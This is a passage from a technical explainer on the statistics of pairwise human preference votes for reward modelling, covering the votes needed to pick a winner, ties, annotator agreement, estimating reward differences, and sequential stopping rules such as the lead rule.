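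The average regret is 2Δ times the chance of picking wrongly. It is largest at an intermediate gap, because a wrong pick loses little when the gap is small and is unlikely when the gap is large. By the normal approximation, this maximum is about 0.17/√n. With 100 votes, picking the majority's choice therefore satisfies on average at most about 1.7 percentage points fewer people than picking the preferred response, whatever p is. A team that only wants to ship a good response can use this bound to choose the number of votes, without setting a minimum gap.

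A buyer who wants to publish a winner for each pair, or say that there is none, needs a test that can end without a winner. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, tests whether p differs from one half. The test wrongly declares a winner on at most 5% of evenly split pairs and is designed to detect a real gap 90% of the time. This takes about 2.63/Δ² votes, which is 42 for the example pair and 263 at p = 0.6. At p = 0.6, that is about four times the 67 votes that a simple majority needs. The extra votes limit false winners on evenly split pairs, where a majority of an odd number of votes always picks a response.

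Some pairs will still look close after the voting, but calling them ties requires separate evidence. Lee warns that an inconclusive result may only mean that there were too few votes, and an interval that contains one half does not prove an even split. For example, a two–two split among four votes rules out almost no value of p. If the minimum gap is 0.1, a confident tie requires the whole interval to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, this takes at least 104 votes, even if they split exactly in half.

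Another option is to drop close pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) did this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using an earlier NVIDIA collection in which annotators graded their preference from −3 to 3 with no zero. They averaged the three most similar grades for each pair, rounded to the nearest whole number and left out the 22% of pairs that came to zero. A pair graded −1, −1 and 1 is left out, even though two of the three annotators chose the same response. If everyone graded their preference as slight, this rule would remove any pair on which three votes split two to one, which happens 56% of the time for the example pair. The rule suits a team that wants clear labels for training, but the remaining pairs have larger gaps than the original set.

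The safest choice is to keep close pairs, mark them as uncertain, and record their vote counts, so that later users can drop them or collect more votes.

### A factor of four in the formula

Some papers define the gap as g = |2p − 1|, the difference between the two responses' expected vote shares, which is twice Δ. The number of votes is then 2 ln(1/δ)/g². If we put g into the formula that uses Δ, we get a quarter of the votes we need.

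Yang, Dai and colleagues (2021) make this slip in *Top-N Recommendation with Counterfactual User Preference Simulation*. They consider a user who prefers one of two items with probability η and a simple vote that decides between them. Their theorem requires ln(1/δ)/(2(1 − 2η)²) observations. Their proof correctly uses Hoeffding's inequality to get an error of e^(−2N(1/2 − η)²) for N observations, but this implies ln(1/δ)/(2(1/2 − η)²) observations, four times as many as the theorem states.

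At p = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, the printed theorem gives 38 votes instead of 150. The 150 votes from Hoeffding's bound are more than necessary, but the true minimum is still 67. With 38 votes, the majority would be wrong about 11% of the time. Yang and colleagues use the theorem only to argue that closer pairs need more samples, which remains true, but a buyer who copied the formula would get more than twice the intended error rate.

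### What to do when annotators see no difference

So far every vote has been for one response or the other, but many forms also let annotators declare a tie. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26% of the votes are ties in MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 pairs with four votes each. Allowing ties affects how many votes it takes to find the preferred response.

Suppose a share t of the population sees no difference, and the rest are split with a gap of Δ. If the form forces a choice and the undecided people guess at random, their votes move p towards one half and the gap shrinks to (1 − t)Δ. We then need 1/(1 − t)² times as many votes. If the form allows ties and we discard them, the gap stays at Δ and we need only 1/(1 − t) times as many votes, to make up for those discarded. With 26% ties, forcing a choice requires 83% more votes than if everyone had a preference,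 and discarding ties requires 35% more. When the gap is small, coding a tie as one half takes about as many votes as discarding it.

This calculation favours a tie option, but it assumes that people who declare a tie would otherwise have guessed. Wang and colleagues left the option out of HelpSteer2-Preference because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. If annotators do find real differences that way, their forced votes are informative, and forcing a choice could be better than allowing ties. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of beauty, gives this view some support. Its annotators declared ties in 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus. They may have overlooked real differences, but they may also have been less careful in general, or agreed less because a tie can't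 match a consensus that one option is better.

Lee found that ties in data from Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of Arena) and the MT-Bench benchmark were concentrated in comparisons with small gaps. Discarding ties therefore makes annotators look more decisive than they were, so the share of ties is worth reporting next to the vote share.

Ties also cause problems when a buyer reduces a few votes to one label. In MultiPref, each pair has two votes from crowdworkers and two from experts in the subject. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, gave each pair one label from the experts and one from the crowdworkers, then counted how often the labels named opposite winners. With only two votes behind each label, many pairs had no majority and needed a rule to settle them. When Jha recorded these splits as ties, the labels named opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs. When Jha instead settled the same splits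 by giving the first response priority over the second, and the second priority over a tie, the figure was 29.8%.

### How large the gaps are in practice

A buyer choosing a minimum gap would like to know what gaps to expect. Published collections rarely have enough votes per pair to estimate p for each one, but they often report how far annotators agree, and agreement depends on the gap. Two independent annotators agree if both choose the first response or both choose the second, so the probability a that they agree is

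a = p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2Δ²

For the example pair this is 62.5%. At p = 0.9 it is 82%, and at p = 0.6 only 52%, hardly more than if both annotators had flipped coins. Solving for p, with the preferred response listed first, gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The average agreement over a whole collection determines the average of Δ² and nothing else about the gaps. Suppose annotators agree on 62.5% of pairs. Every pair might have p = 0.75, in which case nine votes each would be enough to find the preferred responses. But agreement would also be 62.5% if a quarter of the pairs were unanimous and the rest were evenly split. One vote would then be enough for each unanimous pair, while the others would have no preferred response to find.

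A third vote per pair doesn't help distinguish these cases, because three votes are unanimous with probability 1/4 + 3Δ², which again depends only on Δ². A fourth vote does help, because four votes split two to two on 21% of pairs in the first case and 28% in the second. A collection with four or more votes per pair can give some idea of how the gaps are spread if it has many pairs and publishes the individual votes.

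The table lists the annotator agreement reported for several collections. Most of the figures are weighted kappas. A weighted kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect, and it counts strong disagreements more heavily than mild ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and the figures for both come from their paper, *Diverging Preferences*. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, reports how often its annotators chose the same label.

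| Collection | Votes per pair | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | allowed, 26% of votes | kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | possible, from equal ratings | kappa 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 3 to 5 | not allowed | kappa 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 | not allowed | kappa 0.890 after filtering |
| *SocialArena* | 3 | four possible labels | all three agree on 39%, two of three on 53% |

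For votes between two options that annotators choose equally often, kappa is 2a − 1, so p is (1 + √kappa)/2. This gives 0.76 for MultiPref, 0.81 for HelpSteer2 and 0.85 for HelpSteer2-Preference before filtering. These figures are rough because the annotators used graded scales and the weighting reflects the strength of their preferences as well as the direction. Still, they suggest that a pair with p = 0.75 is fairly typical.

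Filtered figures are a poor guide to the population. The same conversion gives 0.97 for HelpSteer2-Preference after Wang and colleagues removed outlying votes, the 10% of pairs with widely spread grades, and the pairs that averaged zero. A buyer who planned from that filtered agreement would expect a single vote to be right 97% of the time. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues published the pairs that averaged zero but did not train on them.

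Ties can also invalidate the conversion. Jha reports that the two experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, but probably counts a tie as a third label, so an expert who declares a tie disagrees with one who slightly prefers the first response. If the experts had only two options, a 50.1% disagreement rate would mean that practically every pair was evenly split. That can't be the case, because on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the experts and the crowdworkers named opposite winners only 9.2% of the time. *SocialArena* has the same problem with four labels. Its figures mean that two annotators picked the same label about 57% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, but we can't turn this into a value of p.

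Direct evidence also shows that gaps vary widely within a collection. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different responses, with at least one holding more than a slight preference, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreements they examined came from matters of taste, such as length and format, or from prompts that allowed more than one reading, so more careful annotators would not widen those gaps.

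Lee measured gaps between models rather than between single responses. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes in Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties, the median gap was 0.32, but a tenth of the pairs had gaps of 0.08 or less. In a collection of comparisons between model-written programs, 41% of the gaps were 0.10 or less. A gap between two models averages over many prompts, and prompts where the weaker model wins cancel some of those where it loses, so the average gap between the models' individual responses must be at least as large. Lee also points out that comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so the Arena figures probably overstate how common large gaps are.

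Few collections have enough votes per pair to identify the preferred response reliably in ordinary pairs. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues assembled four sets of pairs with several judgements per pair, and human annotators judged three of the sets. HelpSteer2 had 3.5 votes per pair on average, MultiPref had 4, and a set of summaries of Reddit posts had 7.6. The original Reddit collection has a single vote for most pairs, and their set includes only 3,217 of its pairs, each with at least two votes. If every pair had p = 0.76, the rough figure for MultiPref, a majority of three votes would pick the wrong response 15% of the time and a majority of five 9% of the time. Since p actually varies between pairs, most of the errors fall on the pairs with p closest to 0.5, where a few more votes would correct few of them.

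## Recovering the reward difference from the votes

Pairs on which almost everyone agrees need the fewest votes to find the preferred response but the most to measure the reward difference. When p = 0.982, a single vote picks the preferred response 98% of the time, but estimating the reward difference to within 0.5 takes about 870 votes, compared with about 82 for the example pair, where p = 0.75.

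### How the conversion magnifies errors

The reward difference is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which we can write as ln p − ln(1 − p). Its slope is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p))

The conversion multiplies a small error in the vote share p̂ by this slope, which is 4 at p = 0.5, 5.3 for the example pair, 11 at p = 0.9 and 101 at p = 0.99. An error of 0.01 in p̂ changes the example pair's estimated reward difference by about 0.05. If p is 0.99, a p̂ of 0.98 makes the estimated reward difference 0.70 too small, and a p̂ of 1 makes it infinite.

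### A number of votes that is always enough

To limit the magnification, we have to assume that p lies between γ and 1 − γ, where γ > 0 is the boundary distance. This is the same as assuming that the reward difference lies between −R and R, with γ = 1/(1 + e^R). A limit of R = 2 gives γ ≈ 0.119, and R = 4 gives γ ≈ 0.018.

The slope of the logistic function at any point is p(1 − p), so within the allowed range it is smallest at the two ends. Call that smallest slope α = γ(1 − γ). If p̂ falls outside the range, we move it to the nearest end, which statisticians call clipping. Now p̂ and p both lie in the range, and the logistic curve between them is at least as steep as α. An error in the reward difference therefore changes p by at least α times as much, which means that

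error in reward difference ≤ |p̂ − p| / α

It is enough to keep the error in p̂ below αη. Putting αη in place of ε in Hoeffding's formula gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2α²η²)

For η = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 670 votes if reward differences go up to 2 and 23,649 if they go up to 4.

These numbers are much too high, because the formula combines two worst cases that never occur together. Hoeffding's bound allows for the variance of an evenly split pair, while α is the slope for the most lopsided pair in the range.

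### Using the variance of a lopsided pair

The vote share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying by the magnification 1/(p(1 − p)) gives the approximate standard deviation of the estimated reward difference, 1/√(n p(1 − p)). If we set 1.96 of these standard deviations equal to η, we get

n = 1.96² / (η² p(1 − p))

The table compares the two formulas for η = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The last column is for a pair at the limit, and pairs closer to an even split need fewer votes.

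| Largest reward difference R | p at that difference | Hoeffding | Variance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 210 | 82 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 670 | 147 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 23,649 | 870 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | about 1.2 million | about 6,230 |

When γ is small, α is almost equal to γ, so Hoeffding's count grows as 1/γ² and the variance-aware count as 1/γ. In terms of the largest reward difference R, the two counts grow roughly as e^(2R) and e^R, respectively.

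For lopsided pairs, the variance-aware formula sets n(1 − p), the expected number of votes for the less popular response, to about 1.96²/η². With η = 0.5, the buyer in effect has to keep collecting votes until about 15 people have disagreed with the majority. If only 1.8% of people disagree, that takes about 870 votes.

The formula approximates the vote share as normally distributed and the log-odds as linear near p. Under the binomial distribution, the chance that the estimate misses by more than 0.5 is about 7% with the 147 votes in the table and 6% with the 870. A buyer who needs a strict guarantee can use Bernstein's inequality with clipping, which requires 1,950 votes for a reward difference of 4, still less than a tenth of Hoeffding's count.

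No analysis of votes on a single pair can avoid the growth with 1/γ. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) measures how well votes can distinguish two candidate reward differences by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the vote distributions they predict. This divergence is half the squared distance between the two differences, multiplied by the slope of the logistic function at some point between them, so each vote gives little evidence where the curve is flat. We can combine this with the argument used for finding the preferred response to show that when the true difference is 4.5, any method that reliably distinguishes it from 3.5 needs about 340 votes on average.

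### When every vote goes the same way

If p = 0.982, ten votes all agree 83% of the time. When they do, the vote share is 1 and the estimated reward difference is infinite. Unanimity is also common on less lopsided pairs when there are few votes. Three votes on the example pair are unanimous 44% of the time.

In training, too, if every vote on a pair goes the same way, a larger reward difference always lowers the average loss, so the fitted difference keeps growing unless something stops it.

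Clipping keeps the estimate finite when the votes are unanimous. With a limit of 4, ten unanimous votes give an estimated reward difference of 4. If the true difference is 2, ten votes are unanimous 28% of the time, and the estimate is then twice the true value. When votes are unanimous, the size of the estimate depends only on the limit the buyer chose, so clipping works best with enough votes to make unanimity rare. A limit below the true difference also adds an error that no number of votes can remove.

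Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) face a similar problem in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* when they measure the error of a whole reward model. Their measure is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a choice that some annotators make, so they cap each logarithm before averaging.

Another remedy is to add half a vote to each side. If S of n votes favour the first response, the estimate becomes

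ln((S + 1/2) / (n − S + 1/2))

With the correction, ten unanimous votes give an estimate of ln 21, or 3.04. For 75 votes out of 100, it only changes the estimate from 1.10 to 1.09.

We can find out why half a vote is the right amount by adding a votes to each side and expanding both logarithms to second order. The average error of the estimate is then approximately

(a − (1 − p)/2) / (np) − (a − p/2) / (n(1 − p))

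With a = 0 this comes to (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p)), so the uncorrected estimate tends to exaggerate the difference. With a = 1/2 both terms equal 1/(2n) and cancel. The expansion is only reliable when each response is expected to get several votes, so the correction doesn't make a very small sample accurate. With three votes, the corrected estimate can only be ±0.51 or ±1.95, and none of these values is within 0.5 of the example pair's 1.10. The largest estimate n votes can give is ln(2n + 1), so the estimate can't reach 4 with fewer than 27 votes, even if they all agree.

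Adding half a vote to each side is also what a Bayesian would do after choosing a particular prior for p, the Jeffreys prior, and estimating p by its posterior mean. A buyer who has votes on many similar pairs can choose a more informative prior. Suppose reward differences in the collection roughly follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ. The most probable reward difference x for a new pair then satisfies

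n(p̂ − σ(x)) = x/τ²

For ten unanimous votes, this gives an estimated reward difference of 2.65 if τ is 2 and 1.63 if τ is 1. The prior improves the estimates on average if it describes the collection of pairs well, but it pulls the estimates for unusually lopsided pairs towards zero. It has less effect as the number of votes grows.

All these remedies give a single number, which doesn't show how uncertain the size of the reward difference still is after ten unanimous votes. An interval shows this uncertainty. The log-odds always rise with p, so converting both ends of an interval for p to log-odds gives an interval for the reward difference with the same coverage. For 75 votes out of 100, the Clopper–Pearson interval for p runs from 0.653 to 0.831, which gives an interval from 0.63 to 1.59 for the reward difference. For ten votes out of ten, the interval for the reward difference starts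 at 0.81 and has no upper limit.

### Supplying rewards to a learning algorithm

A reinforcement learning algorithm can't wait for hundreds of votes every time it needs a reward. The method that Wang and colleagues propose for replacing reward scores with votes, which they call a preference-to-reward interface, buys votes only when it has to. It keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the votes so far, and it measures every reward relative to one fixed reference response. When the learning algorithm requests the reward of a response, the interface works as follows:

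1. If it has already scored this response, it returns the stored score.
2. If all the candidates nearly agree on the reward difference between this response and the reference, it returns the value from any one of them and buys no votes.
3. Otherwise it buys m votes comparing the response with the reference and averages them. It returns the reward difference, within fixed limits, whose logistic value is closest to that average. It then discards any candidate whose squared errors on the scores bought so far add up to too much.

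The third step is the clipped estimate from above. Lemma B.5 in the paper establishes that m needs to grow as ln(1/δ)/(α²η²) to make a score accurate to within η. The lemma gives no constant, but its proof leads to

m ≥ 4 ln(2/δ) / (α²η²)

which is eight times the count we derived from Hoeffding's bound. For reward differences up to 2, with η = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it comes to 5,355 votes instead of 670.

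A factor of two comes from the version of Hoeffding's bound in the proof, which leaves out the 2 in the denominator. A further factor of four comes from clipping. The proof allows the vote share to differ from p by some amount and the clipped estimate to differ from the vote share by the same amount, which doubles the possible error and quadruples the number of votes. But p lies within the limits, so moving an outlying vote share to the nearest limit always brings it closer to p. Clipping therefore never increases the error, and we can drop the factor of four. Wang and colleagues only needed the rate of growth, so their conclusions stand, but a buyer who used the constants in the proof would pay for eight times as many votes as the bound requires.

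Theorem 4 gives the total number of votes for a whole training run. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it grows as d²/(α²η²), where η is the error in rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. Here d is the eluder dimension of the reward functions, roughly the number of times a reward function chosen to fit all the earlier responses can still be wrong about a new one. If the reward is a weighted sum of k features, d is about k.

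One factor of d is the number of responses that need votes. The other arises because the interface sums squared errors over up to d scores before discarding a candidate. To keep that sum small, each score must be accurate to within about η/(8√d), which multiplies the votes per response by d. The total number of votes doesn't depend on how many responses the learning algorithm tries, because the interface can score most of them from the remaining candidates.

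### What more votes cannot settle

So far we have assumed that the logistic function is the correct link between reward differences and votes. Wang and colleagues give a small example showing that if we don't know the link function, different rewards can fit the same votes. Suppose that 70% of people prefer response A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 90.3% prefer A to C. The logistic function fits these figures with rewards of 0.85 for A, 0 for B and −1.39 for C. A different link function, made of two straight lines with the steeper one covering small differences, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

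Now suppose a language model can either always produce B, or produce A with probability 0.61 and C with probability 0.39. The mixture has an average reward of −0.02 with the logistic rewards, so B is better. With the other rewards the average is +0.005, so the mixture is better. Even exact knowledge of all three preference probabilities can't decide between them. (Wang and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way round, with 0.39 for A. With those numbers B wins under both link functions, so the example only works after swapping them.)

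Their other example has a link function with no minimum slope. Everyone votes for the response with the higher reward, however small the difference, so A beats B, B beats C and A beats C every time. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for A, B and C fit these votes perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. B is worth 0 in both cases, but an equal mixture of A and C averages −0.25 in the first and +0.25 in the second. We can therefore infer the order of the responses from these votes, but not how far apart their rewards are.

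The order of the rewards is enough for a system that generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues argue that the order is all a reward model needs, because its purpose is to identify good responses. But reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward of a model whose responses are partly random, and the two examples show that this average can depend on the distances between rewards. For example, those distances affect whether a training run should accept an occasional terrible response in exchange for many slightly better ones.

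Sun and colleagues also give one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic function. Each annotator judges a response by its reward plus a personal bias for that response and always votes for the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution instead gives the Thurstone model, an older alternative to Bradley–Terry.

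The two models give different estimates for lopsided pairs. A pair with p = 0.982 has 3.6 times the reward difference of the example pair under Bradley–Terry and 3.1 times under Thurstone's model. At p = 0.999 the ratios are 6.3 and 4.6. Votes on a single pair can't show which model is right, because both can fit any p. It makes little sense to buy thousands of votes to measure a large reward difference to within a few per cent when the choice of model changes the estimate by more than that.

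### The exponential cost of a wide reward range

Theoretical papers on learning from preferences usually write κ for the largest magnification, which is 1/α here. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that κ can exceed 22,028, although the magnification is only about 4 when the two options are nearly equal. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) give an example where rewards range from −5 to 5, so reward differences reach 10 and κ is about e^10, or roughly 22,000.

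Many guarantees multiply the number of votes by κ or κ². *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) uses κ², which would be about 485 million in that case. The paper's printed formula for κ also mistakenly doubles the exponent. For reward differences up to 4, it gives 2,983 instead of 57, which multiplies the required number of votes by about 2,800. The paper studies comparisons of whole sequences of actions, whose rewards add up to large totals. It also analyses comparisons of single actions, where the relevant differences can be much smaller.

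More generally, we can reduce the votes needed for a large reward difference by splitting it into smaller steps. Suppose the true reward difference between A and C is 4, and response B is halfway between them. We can measure A against B and B against C, each with a difference of 2, and add the results. The errors add up too, but the variance-aware count for an overall error of 0.5 still falls from 870 votes to 586. For a difference of 6, three steps of 2 take about 1,320 votes instead of 6,230. The best step size is about 2.4, where p is 0.92, and at that size the total grows only as the square of the reward difference. This method relies on the Bradley–Terry rule that odds multiply, and on having suitable responses in between.

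In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) build an algorithm on a similar idea. They use it to disprove an earlier conjecture that the exponential growth might be unavoidable when a language model learns from votes on its own responses. The algorithm trains a model to win votes against a fixed opponent, makes the trained model the next opponent, and repeats this about R times, where R is the largest possible reward difference.

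This works because training against a weak opponent can still improve the model by one step. The best response beats the opponent almost every time, so a model trained to do nearly as well must win clearly more than half the votes, which means its reward exceeds the opponent's by a fixed amount. Once the opponent is good enough that no response exceeds its reward by more than 1, a shortfall in the probability of winning corresponds to a shortfall in reward at most 20R times as large, without the exponential factor.

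The resulting number of votes grows as R⁷, which is eventually slower than any exponential, but R⁷ does not fall below e^(2R) until R is between 6 and 7. At R = 4, R⁷ is 16,384 and e^(2R) is 2,981. These figures leave out constants, so they compare only growth, but they suggest the theorem matters mainly for very wide ranges. The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are a linear function of known features.

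An experiment by Chen and colleagues, which used a reward model instead of human annotators, shows the effect of a weak opponent. In one version, both responses in each comparison came from the model being trained, while in the other, one came from the original model. After the second round of training, the two resulting models beat the original almost equally often (86.95% and 86.83% of the time), but their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. Votes comparing each model with the original would hardly have revealed this difference in reward.

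Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that some earlier algorithms do have this problem, so the exponential doesn't come only from a weak analysis. They consider three responses with rewards of 0, R − 2 and R, and an algorithm that always draws the opposing response from a fixed model, which nearly always produces the worst one. The two good responses can win every vote against it, and the algorithm then gives both the maximum reward, missing the difference of 2 between them. Comparing the two directly would reveal this difference quickly, since 88% of people would prefer the better one. With probability at least 1/64, the algorithm keeps missing the difference for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially with R.

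Comparing only responses that the current model favours can also fail. In another of Li and Yan's examples, the algorithm keeps comparing two equally poor responses and never tries the best one. They therefore compare responses from the current model with responses from its previous version. They prove that the total loss of reward grows only polynomially with the reward range, but faster with the number of rounds than in the earlier guarantees. Their proof covers a fixed set of responses without prompts.

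Two papers from September 2026 reduce the dependence on κ for much more general reward functions. Both bound the regret, the total reward lost over T comparisons by not always choosing the best response. As an algorithm improves, it more often compares good responses with each other, so p approaches one half and the magnification approaches 4. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use this to prove that κ affects only a term that grows much more slowly than √T. They conclude that learning from preferences can be as efficient as learning from direct rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result with a different algorithm, although κ² remains in their slower-growing term.

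The slower-growing term can still be the larger one over a very large number of comparisons. For rewards that are a weighted sum of d features, Ben Yahmed and colleagues' bound on the reward lost over T comparisons grows roughly as 2d√T + κd³. With ten features and rewards from −5 to 5, κd³ is about 22 million, and the √T term is smaller than that until T passes a trillion. This calculation ignores constants and logarithms, and the actual loss may be far below the bound. In their simulations, which ran for only 2,000 comparisons among 30 options, their algorithm lost less reward than the existing methods they tested.

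## Stopping as soon as the votes are clear enough

A fixed number of votes per pair has to be large enough for the closest pair that matters, so it is too large for all the others. A team that wants 95% reliability down to a gap of 0.1 collects 67 votes for every pair, although three are enough when p is 0.9. The team can't tell in advance which pairs are easy, but it often can after a few votes.

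The simplest way to save votes is to stop once the remaining votes can't change the majority. In the example pair, the majority of nine votes favors the preferred response 95% of the time. If the buyer stops as soon as one response has five votes, the answers are the same and the buyer needs only 6.5 votes on average. To save more, the buyer has to stop while the majority could still change.

### Why checking an ordinary interval goes wrong

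Computing a 95% interval after every vote and stopping when it excludes one half is more error-prone than computing it once, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck.

We can calculate how often this happens on an evenly split pair, where any declared winner is a mistake. The Clopper–Pearson interval first excludes one half after six unanimous votes, which have probability 2/64. If that doesn't happen, a lead of 7 at the ninth vote is also enough, as is a lead of 8 at the twelfth. Following every possible sequence of votes gives the chance that the buyer has declared a winner so far:

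| Votes checked | Chance of a false winner |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 10.7% |
| 30 | 13.4% |
| 50 | 17.1% |

When the result is checked after every vote, the chance of wrongly declaring a preference for an evenly split pair exceeds 5% by the ninth vote. If voting never ended, that chance would rise to 1, because random variation eventually produces a lead larger than any fixed multiple of √n, where n is the number of votes. The Wilson interval is worse. It excludes one half after four unanimous votes, which an evenly split pair produces one time in eight.

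Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) report in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that companies often make this mistake when they test two versions of a website, although statisticians have known about the problem since the 1960s.

### The lead rule

A much simpler rule is to collect votes until one response is ahead by a fixed number k, and then pick that response. *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2026) analyses this rule as a random walk. The first response's lead starts at 0. Each vote raises it by 1 with probability p and lowers it by 1 with probability 1 − p, until it reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, whose formulas are well known.

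Suppose people prefer the first response, and write φ for the odds p/(1 − p). If the rule picks the first response after b votes for the second, the first must have b + k votes. Any particular order of those votes has probability

p^(b+k) × (1 − p)^b

Now reverse every vote in the sequence. The rule stops at the same point but picks the wrong response, and the probability of this sequence is

p^b × (1 − p)^(b+k)

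The first probability is φ^k times the second, whatever b is. Every correct sequence has a mirror image like this, so the odds that the rule picks correctly are φ^k to 1:

accuracy = φ^k / (1 + φ^k)

The average cost follows from the average lead. Each vote adds 2p − 1 to the lead on average, so by Wald's identity the average final lead is 2p − 1 times the average number of votes. The final lead is k when the rule is right and −k when it is wrong, which gives

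average votes = (k / (2p − 1)) × (φ^k − 1) / (φ^k + 1)

At p = 0.5 this formula divides zero by zero, and the correct value is k². The table gives the accuracy and the average number of votes.

| k | p = 0.9 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99%, 2.4 | 90%, 3.2 | 69%, 3.8 | 60%, 4.0 | 50%, 4 |
| 3 | 99.9%, 3.7 | 96%, 5.6 | 77%, 8.1 | 65%, 8.8 | 50%, 9 |
| 5 | over 99.9%, 6.2 | 99.6%, 9.9 | 88%, 19 | 73%, 23 | 50%, 25 |
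| 8 | over 99.9%, 10 | over 99.9%, 16 | 96%, 37 | 83%, 53 | 50%, 64 |

Raising k by 1 multiplies the odds of a correct choice by φ, while the expected number of votes rises roughly in proportion to k unless the pair is close. A modest number of extra votes can therefore make the choice very reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the rule to repeated answers from a language model to complete a million steps without a mistake. If 90% of the answers at each step are right and the errors are independent, k = 8 gives about a 98% chance of getting every step right, using about ten answers per step. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

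### Wald's sequential test

The lead rule is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test chooses between two exact hypotheses, such as p = 0.75 and p = 0.25. Each vote for the first response is three times as likely under the first hypothesis, so it multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, and each vote for the second divides it by 3. The test stops when the ratio reaches an upper or a lower limit. With limits of 27 and 1/27, it stops when one response leads by three votes.

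Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates takes fewer votes on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. So if the buyer knows the size of the gap but not its direction, the lead rule takes the fewest votes on average of any rule with its error rates. That average exactly equals the lower limit we derived from the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The smallest whole k that keeps the error at or below δ is ln((1 − δ)/δ)/ln φ, rounded up. For δ = 0.05, k is 3 at p = 0.75, 8 at p = 0.6 and 15 at p = 0.55. With these values, stopping early takes an average of 5.6, 37 and 136 votes, which is 38% to 49% fewer than the 9, 67 and 269 that a fixed majority needs.

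### Trying the rule on real labels

Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis tested the rule on two sets of labels with known correct answers. The first, Bluebirds, has 108 images, and 39 crowdworkers gave each image one of two labels. For every image, Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis simulated 1,000 runs by drawing votes at random, with replacement, from its 39 labels. The accuracy and the number of votes closely matched the formulas. This mostly confirms the algebra, as they acknowledge, because drawing labels this way makes the votes independent.

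With k = 2, the rule was right 70.8% of the time and used 3.41 votes on average. A majority vote of five, stopped once the result was certain, was equally accurate and used 3.86 votes on average, so the rule saved only 12%.

Larger values of k hardly helped, and even k = 4 reached only 75.5% after ten votes on average. Most workers were wrong on about a third of the images, and more votes on those images only make the wrong label more certain. This problem doesn't arise when we want to know which response people prefer, because the majority of the population is right by definition.

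The second test used 1,000 alerts about possible money laundering, which 21 junior and 21 senior investigators at a financial institution had labelled. The juniors were right 74.7% of the time and the seniors 84.0%. For 98% accuracy, the formulas require k = 4 for juniors, with an average of 7.9 votes per alert, and k = 3 for seniors, with an average of 4.35. Although a senior's vote costs one and a half times as much as a junior's, using seniors costs 17% less per alert.

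That calculation applies the average accuracy to every alert, which is risky. Suppose the juniors were right 95% of the time on half the alerts and about 54% of the time on the other half. Their average would still be 74.7%, but with k = 4 they would reach the right decision on only 83% of alerts. Preference pairs vary in the same way, so a buyer should choose k based on the smallest gap that matters rather than the average agreement in a collection.

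### What happens on close pairs

The lead rule always picks a response, even when neither is preferred. With k = 3, it picks the preferred response only 65% of the time at p = 0.55. On an evenly split pair, it collects nine votes on average and is equally likely to pick either response. One such pair in ten takes more than 17 votes.

The final tally is a poor guide to whether a pair is evenly split, since a quarter of evenly split pairs finish 3–0. Setting k to 15 would make the rule reliable at p = 0.55, but evenly split pairs would take 225 votes on average, and some would take many more.

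If we know p, the total number of votes doesn't matter either, and 3–0 is exactly as reliable as 10–7. Users of the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk objected to treating such results alike, and the site eventually dropped the rule from its standard options. Their objection was reasonable, because buyers rarely know p, and needing many votes suggests that the pair is close. The Bluebirds runs with k = 2 showed a real but modest difference, with the chosen label right 84% of the time after a 2–0 finish and 80% after a 4–2 finish.

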